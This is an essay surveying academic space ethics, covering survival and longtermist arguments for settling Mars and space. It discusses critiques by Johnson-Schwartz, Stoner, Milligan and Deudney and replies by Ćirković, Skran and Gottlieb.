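# Academic space ethicists on whether humanity should expand into space

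## The argument that humanity must settle space to survive

Space ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with what people may, should or must do beyond Earth. Its topics include weapons and debris in orbit, the contamination of other worlds, and whether people should live in space permanently. The field is young. In *Philosophers On Space Exploration* (2021), written with Green and colleagues, the philosopher Kelly Smith compared it to the philosophy of biology in the 1980s, "largely ignored by traditionalists" and wide open for new work.

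In 2019, the journal *Futures* published a special issue on the ethics of colonizing space, which grew out of an email argument and a conference panel in Reno, Nevada, the year before. In *The Great Colonization Debate* (2019), by Smith, Abney and colleagues, all fifteen contributors debate whether there is a duty to preserve humanity through colonization, and whether anyone may send people into what will probably be a hellish life. Wichita State University reported in *WSU Philosopher Contributes to 'The Great Colonization Debate'* that some held that humans have no business in space until they can manage the Earth responsibly, while others thought colonies might be the best long-term chance of saving humanity and other species.

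Three writers have done much to shape the sceptical side of this debate. J. S. Johnson-Schwartz, who taught philosophy at Wichita State University from 2014 to 2024, published as James S. J. Schwartz in her earlier work, including *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* (2020). Tony Milligan, a Scottish philosopher, wrote *Nobody Owns the Moon* (2015), and he and Johnson-Schwartz edited a volume on the ethics of space exploration. Charles Cockell is an astrobiologist who also writes political philosophy. None of them rejects outright the idea of a space settlement, meaning a permanent community beyond Earth where people live and raise children. They doubt that settlement is urgent, that the duty to prolong humanity overrides other duties, and that settlers will be free by default.

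The case they are answering is mostly a case about survival. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, boils it down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. We ought to do whatever will make the human species last as long as possible.
2. Settling Mars will probably make it last as long as possible.
3. So we ought to settle Mars.

The Mars premise rests on the idea that humanity is safer living on more than one world. Mars is the usual example, but another world would do as well. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, gave a typical version of the argument in a 2016 talk, *Remarks by Brian Green*. He said that asteroids, volcanic eruptions and pandemics have always threatened people, and that people have now added nuclear war, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and other dangers. In this argument, a single self-sustaining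 settlement, meaning one that could last indefinitely without supplies from Earth, would allow humanity to survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth.

If each inhabited world has a one in ten chance of losing its whole population in a given century, humanity's chance of extinction that century is one in ten with one world, one in a hundred with two, and one in a thousand with three. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the critic Tabas quotes in *[To] the last [be] human*, argues more generally that humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of inhabited worlds keeps growing, provided the risks to them are independent of one another. The risks are not independent if a war spreads between planets or a disease travels on a supply ship. Nor are they independent if a Martian town still needs spare parts from Earth, because it would die out soon after Earth did.

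Some critics think settlement could make things worse. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations, Émile Torres argued in the *Nautilus* article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that annihilation might become more likely as humanity spread from world to world. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calling this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warning that such scepticism might delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Johnson-Schwartz, whose essay in the 2019 issue was titled "Space settlement: What's the rush?", has her own doubts about the Mars premise, largely about timing.

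### Longtermism and the cost of delay

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Longtermists also have a case for settling space, but it differs from the survival argument because it concerns how many people live and how good their lives are, not just how long humanity lasts. If ten thousand people huddled under the Martian surface for a billion years, humanity would have survived, but a longtermist would see a terrible waste because the galaxy could have held far more people living better lives.

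William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, makes what he calls the "moral case for space settlement" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a passage that Tabas reproduces. A civilization confined to Earth could last for hundreds of millions of years, but the stars will still be shining trillions of years from now. The Milky Way contains a hundred billion stars and is one of twenty billion galaxies that people could ever affect. MacAskill concludes that if a civilization on that scale would flourish, bringing it about is of "enormous importance".

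This case rests on the claims that a good life is worth having, that it is worth no less for beginning a million years from now or around another star, and that more such lives are better than fewer. Its strength is that it doesn't depend on forecasting any particular disaster. Philosophers dispute the third claim. Tabas objects that it leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small one whose lives are excellent. This is a real difficulty, and MacAskill's answer, that the conclusion "is not quite so repugnant as it first seems", will not satisfy everyone. But Tabas overstates it in writing that the longtermist sum would be the same if everyone in the future lived the worst life imaginable, because each life that is worse than nothing lowers the total.

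In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) observes that stars are burning away energy that an advanced civilization could use to support worthwhile lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support about 10^10 biological humans, somewhat more than live on Earth now, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, or roughly three billion seconds, every second of delay in colonizing it would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

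That is Bostrom's cautious figure. His larger one assumes that computers could run human minds. If a star's energy could power 10^42 operations per second, and a brain needs about 10^17, then the supercluster could host around 10^38 minds at once, and the loss comes to about 10^29 lives per second. These exponents are too rough to rely on heavily, and Bostrom himself says that what matters is that they are huge.

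Bostrom nevertheless advises utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than to settle space as fast as possible. A delay forfeits a tiny fraction of the future's value, whereas an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, destroys nearly all of it. Suppose the resources of space will last a billion years and yield value at a steady rate. A year's delay then forfeits about a billionth of the total, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay would forfeit. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

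So longtermism requires that humanity settle space eventually, but does not by itself require haste. A humanity that stayed on one planet forever would have lost most of its potential, even if it lived there comfortably. But a longtermist should be willing to wait ten thousand years for a slightly better chance of settling space at all. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, reached much the same practical conclusion in the volume that Johnson-Schwartz and Milligan edited. Baum (2016) argues that outer space is of paramount importance for a consequentialist who values good outcomes equally wherever they occur, but that people today should put less effort into colonizing it and more into preventing catastrophes that would end civilization.

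Bostrom's reasoning still gives longtermists a reason to build a settlement soon if it would soon reduce existential risk by more than the same money would on Earth. The argument then depends again on whether a Mars settlement would do that. The astronomical number of possible future lives doesn't help answer this question, because it multiplies the value of any reduction in risk, whether from a town on Mars or from better control of pathogens on Earth.

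Bostrom finds a better argument for speed in a "person-affecting" view, which holds that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years each, and not because it prevents billions of later people from being born. That makes it a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. Bostrom adds, however, that some people alive today might survive to enjoy a settled cosmos if medicine could halt ageing, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. They could benefit enormously, but only if the technology arrives before they die. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of human extinction against the risk of people dying of old age, while someone who wants the greatest total well-being should always choose safety.

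### Is there a duty to last as long as possible?

The survival argument also needs the moral premise that we should maximize the longevity of the species. For a long time, hardly anyone in space ethics examined this premise. Stoner lists eleven works that grant it, at least for the sake of argument, including one each by Cockell, Johnson-Schwartz and Stoner himself. He knows of only two publications that examine it in a way at all similar to his. Adam Potthast's essay in the 2019 *Futures* issue gives examples of human survival that nobody should want, and Milligan's 2015 book gives the premise a qualified defence, based on what we owe to members of our moral community.

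Green is its most forthright defender. In the 2016 remarks he follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the only categorical imperative is that humankind must exist. Morality cannot exist without people, so anyone who wants to act morally must want people to exist. Green calls this the highest moral principle. It is also why he wants settlement to happen quickly, since he thinks risks on Earth are getting worse and orbital debris or some other setback could close off access to space for a long time. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics summarizes his 2019 position in *Why we Should Terraform the Galaxy*, which describes the idea that humanity deserves its extinction and should leave other worlds alone as a "necrotic ideology".

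In his textbook *Space Ethics* (2022), which Stoner quotes, Green goes further and argues that the people he calls eco-nihilists are incoherent. They think humanity is so destructive that it ought to die out. Since humans are the only ethically aware beings we know of, the eco-nihilists are making "an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe", which Green thinks contradicts its own basis.

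Even if Green's charge were sound, it would not apply to most opponents of the premise. People can deny that we should *maximize* the longevity of the species without wanting extinction, if they think that lasting longer is one good among several and that past some point the others matter more. Stoner could have given Green this easier reply, but he defends the preference for extinction itself.

He argues through a story in which Bea Schaeffer-Wulf, an explorer, crashes on a distant planet called Claire, with her engines and radio beyond repair. The planet is full of life, including a community of gentle, clever, crustacean-like creatures, the Rock Lobsters, who show Bea their sand paintings and tend her wounds. They are kind but have no concept of obligation, so Bea is the only moral agent on the planet. Then the animals begin to die, and Bea discovers that human brain waves disrupt the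 metabolism of nearly everything living on Claire. Thousands of species will be extinct within a decade unless she dies, in which case they will recover. She tries every technical fix she can think of, and when none works she stops eating.

Bea removes the only moral agent from her world for moral reasons, and this is not contradictory. Stoner compares her to a soldier who falls on a grenade to save friends. Green might answer that people on Earth can still keep morality going. Stoner replies that Bea cannot know that, and that it would be strange if losing contact with Earth obliged her to stay alive when doing so would harm Claire terribly.

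This seems right, and it reveals a mistake in the argument from Jonas. People must exist to act morally, but it doesn't follow that morality always requires them to go on existing. Similarly, only the living can keep promises, but it is sometimes permissible to die keeping one. One might object that Bea doesn't know whether humanity is alive elsewhere, so she can still hope that it is. If she were certain that she was the last human being, her choice would be harder but still coherent.

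Stoner goes further, arguing that our position on Earth is relevantly like Bea's on Claire, so we too should choose extinction, by ceasing to have children. Like Bea, we have caused ecosystems to collapse and expect to cause more destruction, though we act without malice and value the creatures we harm. He rejects several proposed differences between the cases. Our extinction would require a collective decision, but five hundred explorers who crashed on Claire would also have to decide collectively, and that would not excuse them. Nobody on Earth would have to die early, but that makes our sacrifice smaller than Bea's. The Rock Lobsters are charming, but the traits they combine are also found in elephants, pigs and octopuses.

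Stoner's analogy between Bea and humanity is weakest on the question of whether people could change. Bea cannot control her brain waves, but perhaps humans can learn to live without wrecking their surroundings. Stoner doubts it, because humans seem to have driven large animals extinct everywhere they went, long before capitalism or industry. In case he is wrong, he imagines a second Bea, who could change her thought patterns with some effort but would rather not. He argues that she must either change or die, and may not carry on as before while hoping to become a better person one day.

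But if humans are like the second Bea, they have a duty to change or die, and they can fully meet it by reforming. The story gives no reason to prefer extinction to reform. Stoner's conclusion that we should leave therefore rests on the claim that reform is impossible, or at least that we will never manage it. The evidence for that claim is our bad record, which is much weaker evidence than the physical law that traps the first Bea.

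One could also reject the comparison between Bea and humanity on other grounds. Bea's presence will wipe out nearly all life on Claire, while human damage on Earth, though appalling, is partial and uneven. Bea has run out of technical options, but humanity has not. And Claire is better off without Bea for as long as the story lasts, whereas Earth's animals also face asteroids, which only humans could deflect. Some contributors to the 2019 debate held a view similar to this last point, hoping that colonies would save non-human species as well.

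Stoner's modest thesis holds up much better than his ambitious one. He shows that a person can prefer extinction without contradiction and without hating people, but not that we should prefer it. That leaves a real duty to keep humanity going, but one that other duties can outweigh, and the survival argument needs a much stronger duty. If the duty to prolong the species must be weighed against duties to people alive now, to other species, and to the children who would grow up on Mars, then showing that a settlement would add to humanity's expected lifespan doesn't yet show that anyone should build it.

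### Whose survival?

Other critics question who "humanity" includes. The anthropologist John Traphagan called his contribution to the 2019 issue "Which humanity would space colonization save?" An openDemocracy article written just after the 2016 American election, *Will black people also be excluded from Mars?*, had already taken up D. N. Lee's question of "whose version of humanity is being targeted for saving". In *What do we need to ask before settling space?* (Schwartz, Wells-Jensen and colleagues 2021), Traphagan, Johnson-Schwartz and three co-authors call for a "humanitarian review" of who gets to take part in a proposed settlement and who benefits. They want the review to continue after the settlers have left and while the settlement grows. They point out that the direct beneficiaries of a settlement are the settlers and their descendants. If a catastrophe destroyed civilization on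 Earth, the people who had stayed behind would not live to benefit from the species' survival.

In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) rejects these objections and defends the right of space advocates to say "we" and mean the whole species. He argues that there is biologically only one humanity, so there are not several to choose among. Reversing Traphagan's title, he asks, "Which humanity would an existential cataclysm destroy?" The answer is obviously all of it, and he thinks the question of which humanity would be saved must be just as trivial. He also notes that the sceptics say "we" all the time, as in the subtitle of Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's *A City on Mars*, which uses the word three times.

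His favourite comparison is with the eradication of smallpox. He argues that everyone would find it obtuse to ask the doctors who eradicated it which humanity they were saving, or for a Chicago resident in the 1970s to see no point in helping West Bengal because Chicago had long been free of the disease. He asks why the same question is considered respectable when it is about Mars.

Eradicating smallpox protected everyone from the disease, whereas a settlement on Mars would protect only the people living there. The symmetry between saving and destroying fails for the same reason, since a catastrophe can kill everyone but a refuge can hold only some people. Ćirković also says that nobody in a shipwreck would ask "A lifeboat for whom?", but the passengers would ask that if there were too few boats.

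He has better replies. He suggests that any given person has some small chance of living in a settlement, and that a disaster might not kill everyone on Earth, in which case an advanced settlement could help the survivors rebuild. He also argues that people can benefit from great projects they take no part in, just as he enjoys the Bolshoi Ballet though he is too clumsy to dance with it. The point about rebuilding is good, but it requires a settlement rich enough to send help across space just after losing its only trading partner.

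Ćirković is right that the survival of the species is a perfectly clear idea, and Traphagan's question doesn't refute either premise of the survival argument, but it does affect what its proponents can ask of people. Those who pay for a Martian refuge and stay on Earth are mostly paying so that strangers can outlive them. A longtermist will think that an excellent reason to pay, but on the person-affecting view that Bostrom describes, it is a rather weak one unless the people paying expect to get a place in the refuge themselves.

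## Johnson-Schwartz: scientific exploration before settlement

Johnson-Schwartz began as an advocate of expansion. *Our Moral Obligation to Support Space Exploration* (2011) argues that people have a duty to explore space because they have duties to survive as a species and to protect the environment. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the paper's three arguments for this premise by premise on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. The argument from resources is that people will eventually use up what they need on Earth and have to get more from space. The argument from asteroids is that an impact will very probably make Earth uninhabitable one day unless people learn to prevent it. The argument from solar burnout is that the sun will die, so people will have to move to other stars.

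Robots can mine and deflect asteroids, so only the argument from solar burnout clearly requires anyone to live away from Earth, and the sun will not burn out for about five billion years. Danaher doubts that people can reason morally about such timescales. Johnson-Schwartz's work, even at its most expansionist, therefore gave little reason to hurry to Mars.

Johnson-Schwartz did defend having a backup. Critics feared that people who expected to find resources in space would squander those on Earth. According to Danaher's *The Moral Duty to Explore Space (2)* (2018), Johnson-Schwartz thought this objection was like refusing to put lifeboats on a yacht in case they made the guests careless about fire. Some fires start even when guests are careful, so the yacht should have lifeboats anyway.

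Johnson-Schwartz soon put science first, while still accepting a duty to survive. In *Prioritizing scientific exploration* (2014), Johnson-Schwartz argued that the moral case for space science is more compelling than the case for developing space, for instance by mining it. The 2020 book *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* undercuts the old argument from resources. According to its chapter abstracts on PhilPeople, most of the easily accessible resources in space are too scarce to relieve shortages on Earth. Johnson-Schwartz gave examples in a 2020 interview, rebroadcast as the Planetary Society's *The Moral Case for Space Science* (2025). The permanently shadowed craters at the Moon's poles may hold only a few cubic kilometres of ice, and a spacecraft with a reasonable amount of fuel can reach very few near-Earth asteroids in any year.

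### What makes science worth more

The book begins by testing the usual reasons for spaceflight. Johnson-Schwartz compares them to "a tenet of some kind of spaceflight religion", a line quoted in ROOM magazine's review of the book (2020). Regression analyses show no clear effect of American spaceflight on scientific literacy or on how many people take science and engineering degrees. Polls suggest the public isn't especially interested in astrobiology. Johnson-Schwartz thinks a better reason is the value of scientific knowledge, both in itself and for its effects.

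The argument that knowledge is valuable in itself starts from how people behave. Many people work hard to understand the universe with no prospect of making money from it, much as they seek out art for the experience. Johnson-Schwartz argues that a theory of value has to account for this behaviour, and that we normally call something intrinsically valuable when people value it for its own sake.

One objection is that the same reasoning seems to make a city on Mars intrinsically valuable too, since plenty of people would love to see one whether or not it ever saved anybody. Johnson-Schwartz could answer that valuing truth helps explain the whole scientific worldview, while wanting a Martian city explains very little. But Johnson-Schwartz concedes that not every culture shares that worldview, so this part of the case will mostly persuade people who already care about science.

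The argument from effects is easier to accept. A geological theory that works well on Earth may fail on Mars or on Saturn's moon Titan, and when scientists revise its principles, they improve everything else that relies on them. Einstein's questions about riding on a ray of light eventually led to laser eye surgery, though nobody trying to improve surgery in the 1890s would have thought of a laser. This argument is a more careful version of the claim that space programmes pay for themselves in spin-offs. The popular examples of spin-offs are often wrong, since the Apollo programme used Tang, Teflon and Velcro but didn't invent them.

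For the argument about settlement, Johnson-Schwartz only needs to show that space science is more valuable than settlement in the near future. None of this shows that space science is more valuable than deep-sea exploration or cancer research.

### When science and settlement conflict

Johnson-Schwartz concludes that science should come first for now where it conflicts with settlement, but that settlers can otherwise go ahead. Conflicts would be common, though, because undisturbed places are the best ones to study. A geologist who finds an odd rock near a Martian mine may not know whether an impact threw it there or a miner dumped it. Johnson-Schwartz therefore proposes in the book to widen planetary protection, the rules against carrying Earth life to other worlds or bringing harmful material back. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in Wichita State University's *WSU Philosopher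 Publishes Book on Space Exploration*, the rules currently cover places that matter to the search for life, and Johnson-Schwartz would extend them to every site of interest to space science.

The most serious conflict is over life on Mars. Johnson-Schwartz warns that extensive human activity there too soon could make the question of Martian life "permanently unanswerable". Stoner (2017), in *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars*, collects evidence that Earth life can survive the trip. Spores of a common soil fungus stayed viable for nearly two years on the outside of the International Space Station, and most lichens recover within a day of returning from exposure to space. Robotic probes have almost certainly carried dormant microbes to Mars already, even though engineers swab them with alcohol and bake the heat-resistant parts. Engineers cannot use heat to sterilize people, and a town's residents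 would constantly shed bacteria, yeasts and fungi.

A minority of scientists think this fear is exaggerated. Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argue that if Earth microbes could live on Mars, rocks thrown off Earth by ancient impacts have probably delivered some already. "Permanently" may also be too strong, since gene sequencing could often identify microbes that had arrived recently from Earth. But sequencing couldn't bring back native life that those microbes had wiped out.

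One possible compromise is to divide Mars into zones for science, habitation and mining, an idea that USC News' *Humanity Can't Afford to Keep Space Pristine* traces to the US government and the National Research Council. Zoning would work well for rocks but less well for microbes, which could spread between zones in dust storms that can cover the whole planet.

It is harder for Johnson-Schwartz to say when the period reserved for science should end. Johnson-Schwartz suggests waiting until the scientific community is satisfied, but scientists always have more questions, and Johnson-Schwartz expects some geologists to keep asking them for a very long time. One critic calculated that visiting every near-Earth asteroid might take ten million years at the present rate, and that mining companies would get there much sooner. Johnson-Schwartz replies that nothing would oblige those companies to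 share their samples, and advises impatient settlers to lobby for bigger science budgets. In *Mars: science before settlement* (2019), Johnson-Schwartz recommends that Mars scientists give priority to the investigations that settlement most threatens. This rule is more workable because those investigations could eventually be completed.

### The case against hurrying

The book's chapter on settlement, *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement* (2020), argues roughly as follows:

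1. In principle, we have a duty to settle space so that humanity survives in the long term.
2. Scepticism about duties to future generations does not defeat this duty.
3. For the foreseeable future, settlements will not be an effective means of survival.
4. For the time being, science should take priority over settlement.
5. Settlements would risk wrongfully exploiting the settlers and their descendants, and would be impermissible if they reduced people's reproductive autonomy.
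6. So there is no urgent need to settle space.

The main sceptical worry behind the second premise is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Who gets born depends on small accidents, such as when a couple conceives. Suppose one generation uses up the world's resources and people two centuries later live poorly as a result. If the earlier generation had been thriftier, different couples would have met at different times, and different people would have been born. The people who live poorly can't complain that the waste made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If our only duties to the future are duties not to make particular people worse off, we seem to have no duty to conserve resources for later generations. We also seem to have no duty to keep the species going, because people who are never born have no complaint.

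In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb reports the answer that Johnson-Schwartz suggested that year: the duty is only to ensure that people continue to come into existence, not that they have a certain level of well-being. Since this duty isn't owed to anyone in particular, it doesn't matter who the future people are. Gottlieb finds it hard to make sense of a duty to ensure that people exist without a duty to ensure that their lives are worth living. He has a point, because a miserable colony would satisfy the first duty. But the answer is easy to repair, since a duty to ensure that there are people with good lives doesn't depend on who they are either.

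The non-identity problem also complicates the fifth premise, about exploitation. Johnson-Schwartz worries most about the first children born on Mars. Their parents could sign a contract, but the children would have had no choice. They might spend their lives in a small habitat where opening the wrong door could kill everyone, and their bodies might be too well adapted to Mars for them ever to move to Earth. Yet if the settlers had waited two hundred years, these particular children would not have been born. If their lives are worth living on the whole, it is unclear how settling Mars sooner harmed them.

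Exploitation is a better objection than harm here, because someone can exploit people while benefiting them. A boatman who demands a drowning man's life savings for a rescue leaves him better off but still wrongs him. Similarly, it could be wrong to create children for the sake of the species' survival or a company's profits and give them a much worse start than later children would have had if settlers had waited. Johnson-Schwartz insists that the settlers would be founding a new society, whose hardships they would have chosen, rather than joining an old one with its own traditions.

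People already raise children in harsh places on Earth, such as the Arctic settlements Danaher mentions in his reply to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who thinks Earth is humanity's proper place. But children who hate the Arctic can leave when they grow up, which may not be possible for those born in a space settlement.

The third premise, that early settlements won't protect us, rests on Johnson-Schwartz's forecast that there won't be thriving societies in space for at least a century, assuming no transformative technology arrives first. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or whether a town could keep drilling for ice without damaging the ground beneath it. Nobody is sure how many settlers would be needed. Johnson-Schwartz has seen estimates of the genetic minimum as low as 40 or 50 people, though figures in the hundreds are more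 common. Gottlieb cites an estimate of 5,000, and Elon Musk's plan calls for a million.

The smallest settlements are the most worrying. A population of fifty could stay genetically healthy only if the right people had children together, and Johnson-Schwartz imagines a governor ordering two settlers to have a baby. Johnson-Schwartz thinks it would be wrong to build such a settlement, and that it would probably fail anyway, leaving humanity without a backup population.

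### What if the window closes?

Waiting is only sensible if there will still be a chance to go later. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, argues that there may not be. Dale Skran writes for the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement. He fears that a nuclear war or a pandemic could end our ability to reach space, or that people could simply lose interest, because they turn against growth or retreat into virtual worlds. He doesn't claim to know that the window is short. His argument is that we don't know how long it is, and he sets out three cases:

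| How long the window stays open | We push for settlement | We settle slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Too short for any settlement | Extinction | Extinction |
| Long enough if we push | Survival | Extinction |
| Very long | Survival | Survival |

In this table, pushing never does worse than waiting, and in the middle case it does much better. If the table is right, delay has no advantage for survival.

But Johnson-Schwartz denies the table's assumption that pushing works whenever there is time for it to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement founded now has a 0.1 chance of succeeding and one founded later has a 0.5 chance. If *c* is the chance that the window closes in the meantime, waiting succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − *c*), so founding now is the better bet only if *c* exceeds 0.8. If the wait lasted two centuries, the window would need a better than 55% chance of closing in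 each of them, which is a very gloomy view of the future. With a 0.3 chance of success now, however, *c* would only have to exceed 0.4, which some people who worry about extinction might accept.

The model leaves out a lot, most importantly the possibility of trying again. If a failed early attempt did no damage, we could go now and still have the later chance, so going now would always be better. If failure lowered the later attempt's chance of success, waiting could be better again. With a one in ten chance of the window closing, an early failure that cut the later chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4 would be enough to make waiting better.

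Much therefore depends on whether we would learn from early failures or use up resources we need later. Skran thinks that waiting for technology to develop by itself is like waiting for Godot, and that people make breakthroughs by taking on immense challenges. Johnson-Schwartz fears that careless use of the Moon's ice and the nearest asteroids could leave us unable to go any further. Both could be right about different projects. Engineers would learn a lot from a rotating space station in Earth orbit while doing little damage, whereas a mine in a lunar polar crater could use up ice that will not return for millions of years.

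The model also measures only survival, leaving out the suffering of settlers, the science that haste would destroy, and the possibility of spending the same money on keeping the window open. And it treats every closed window as equally bad, though Skran admits that some of his "extinctions" mean only that humanity loses any hope of settling space. A humanity that gave up on growth might live on Earth for a very long time before a natural disaster killed it. Many people, unlike longtermists, would not call that a catastrophe.

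Skran and Johnson-Schwartz disagree less about timing than one might expect. Skran wants a self-sustaining economy in low Earth orbit within ten years and one reaching the Moon over the following fifty, but he expects a truly self-sustaining civilization only hundreds of years after that. He writes that humanity's chances of survival will "materially improve" only then. He considers it urgent to start the process, which includes winning the legal right to mine. They do disagree about mining, since Johnson-Schwartz's book argues against laws that encourage it. But someone could accept Skran's case for cheap rockets and orbital stations without wanting to raise children on Mars this century.

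### Leaving Mars alone

Stoner's 2017 case against colonizing Mars is more radical than Johnson-Schwartz's. It rests on two principles that he thinks most people already accept. Each creates a defeasible duty, meaning one that other duties or reasons can outweigh.

The principle of scientific conservation forbids destructive research if it threatens what is valuable about the thing being studied, or if a gentler method would do. One of Stoner's examples is from 1964, when a graduate student named Donald Currey got his drill stuck in a bristlecone pine in Nevada, cut the tree down to retrieve it, and counted 4,844 rings. The tree had been the oldest known living organism on Earth. Stoner thinks a Mars colony would break both parts of the principle, because it would contaminate the planet and because clean robots could do the research instead, perhaps with people steering them from orbit.

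Under the "tread lightly" principle, visitors to a wilderness should leave it so that, after a suitable time, it is just as it would have been if nobody had come. Stoner imagines cavers who smash every crystal in a cave so remote that no one else will ever see it. They do wrong, though the cave contains no life and no later visitor loses anything. If that is right, we should show restraint on a lifeless Mars too, even after the research is finished. Johnson-Schwartz asks settlers to wait, but the tread lightly principle would keep them away permanently unless they had a weightier reason to go.

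Stoner argues that survival, the obvious reason to settle Mars, doesn't favour doing so. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would still have oxygen, a magnetic field and bearable air pressure, all of which Mars lacks. Detecting and deflecting asteroids, and storing seeds and knowledge safely, would be cheaper and more effective than settling Mars. Mars also wouldn't protect us from war or environmental destruction, since we would bring those threats with us.

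Gottlieb accepts both of Stoner's principles for the sake of argument but replies that survival outweighs them. In his main example, archaeologists find a new pyramid that contains our best chance of a cure for cancer, but they would have to destroy the pyramid to get it. He thinks they obviously may destroy it. He thinks most people would go ahead even in harder cases. The pyramid might hold only one essential ingredient of the cure, as Mars might be only a stepping stone to somewhere better, or the attempt might have just a 30% chance of success, which he offers as a conservative estimate for a Mars colony. He adds that saving the species matters more than curing cancer.

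Gottlieb is right that survival could outweigh a duty to leave Mars alone. He also identifies a mistake Stoner makes about war. People might take their quarrels to Mars, but a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily spread there. Distance would also help against a pandemic, whereas better telescopes would not help against either threat.

Gottlieb's examples do less to show that colonizing Mars is worth the expense. He gives no calculation for the 30%, and he describes the pyramid as our best shot, while Stoner disputes that Mars is. The cases also differ morally, because nobody has to be born inside the pyramid. Gottlieb treats the settlers' well-being and liberty as secondary measures of success, and warns against expecting "a pleasure cruise". Johnson-Schwartz would say that this underrates what we owe to children who never agreed to come. Gottlieb doesn't claim to have proved a duty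 to colonize Mars. He says a proof would require, among other things, a full comparison with measures such as cutting nuclear stockpiles and limiting climate change.

He argues that we should go as soon as we are able, just as sensible people buy health insurance before they are dying. That is a good reason to prepare early. But if Johnson-Schwartz is right that no settlement could thrive for at least a century, settlement can't yet provide that protection, and spending the century on science would delay it very little. The choice would be hard only if a self-sustaining settlement became possible before scientists had finished looking for life on Mars.

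## Milligan and Cockell: competing duties and the danger of tyranny

Even if a settlement would protect humanity, building it might break other duties. Milligan (2011) makes this point in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life* while examining an argument for private ownership in space. Proponents of the argument accept a duty to ensure that humanity survives and, like Skran, fear that the chance to settle space may not last. They add that private companies will invest enough only if they can own what they find, so governments should recognize property rights in asteroids and eventually on the Moon and planets.

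Milligan accepts that we have a duty to preserve the species. Most of us would prefer humanity to continue, and he thinks this preference indicates a real obligation. But he thinks other considerations can outweigh it, and that it would be "more than a little fanatical" to pursue it by any means and at any cost. If preserving the species outweighs everything else, it must also outweigh the interests of all its individual members, who become vehicles for its survival.

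This objection works best against people who value the species for its own sake. A longtermist like MacAskill can reply that he values individuals rather than the species, including the trillions who haven't been born yet. But people alive now could still be treated merely as a means of producing those later individuals if their interests count for almost nothing beside those of so many descendants.

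Milligan's main example is what settlement would require. Barring some unimagined invention, voyages beyond the solar system would need nuclear technology. Even settlers within the solar system would probably need slight genetic modification, as would the other creatures they took with them, and developing it would involve a long period of experiments on animals. Yet we may also have a duty to live more justly and with more care for the environment. Milligan suggests that our willingness to restrict or abandon such practices is a test of whether we take that duty seriously.

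The animal experiments are the most serious of these problems, because the animals suffer and get nothing in return. But someone who accepts animal experiments to treat human diseases will probably accept them to prevent human extinction. Nuclear technology is a weaker example, since many environmentalists favour nuclear power.

Milligan doesn't claim to have a "knock-down argument" against settlement. Anyone can reply that survival is the greater duty, so he looks for other considerations to decide between the duties. If settlement relieved population pressure and so slowed global warming, that would count strongly in its favour, but it would come far too late for the present crisis. A consideration against settlement is that people have neglected other species for so long that something like restorative justice may require human interests to give way. That history is a good reason to treat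 animals better, but people could make amends by giving up factory farming, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up their best chance of survival.

Milligan's book *Nobody Owns the Moon* (2015) applies the same approach to mining, tourism and terraforming. A description on the journal Space Policy's website calls space ethics "fundamentally dilemmatic", meaning that no single consideration, even survival, can settle its questions. Vincent (2021), in *Fly Us to the Moon and Let Us Live Among the Stars*, reports some considerations Milligan wants people to weigh. A botched early attempt to terraform a planet could deny later generations the chance to do it properly. Defacing the Moon would be a kind of vandalism because it means so much to human cultures. Expansion might also turn out to be a "mere relocation of existing flaws".

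Sean McMahon, who reviewed the book for the Astrobiology Society in *'Nobody Owns the Moon' by Tony Milligan* (2017), thinks genuine perplexity is better than the false confidence that comes from oversimplifying. Vincent warns that some readers will find Milligan's reluctance to take sides frustrating. That frustration would be reasonable, because Milligan doesn't say whether other considerations would override this defeasible duty often or almost never.

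### Deudney's case for postponement

The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion would increase the risk of extinction. In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024), Milligan picks out four dangers. Weapons in space could make nuclear war on Earth more likely. Building and maintaining space infrastructure could push the world towards a single authoritarian state. A technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them into it. A Mars colony might eventually fight a war with Earth that threatened civilization.

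Deudney concludes that ambitious expansion is "deeply undesirable for humanity and the Earth for at least several centuries". He would keep the satellites that monitor the climate and arms treaties. As Crawford (2022) makes clear in *Dark Skies*, a review of the book, Deudney also accepts that people must leave Earth in the very long term.

Milligan calls this a special-domain view, one that treats space as a place that leads to utopia or catastrophe. The hope that seeing Earth from orbit will transform humanity is another. Milligan prefers to treat space as a normal domain, one more area of ordinary ethics, where he expects expansion to cause some real damage but do more good than harm. He accepts that some things will change. For example, a small settlement might have reason to limit abortion because having children in space could be difficult, but it would also have reason not to ban it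 because its life support could sustain only so many people.

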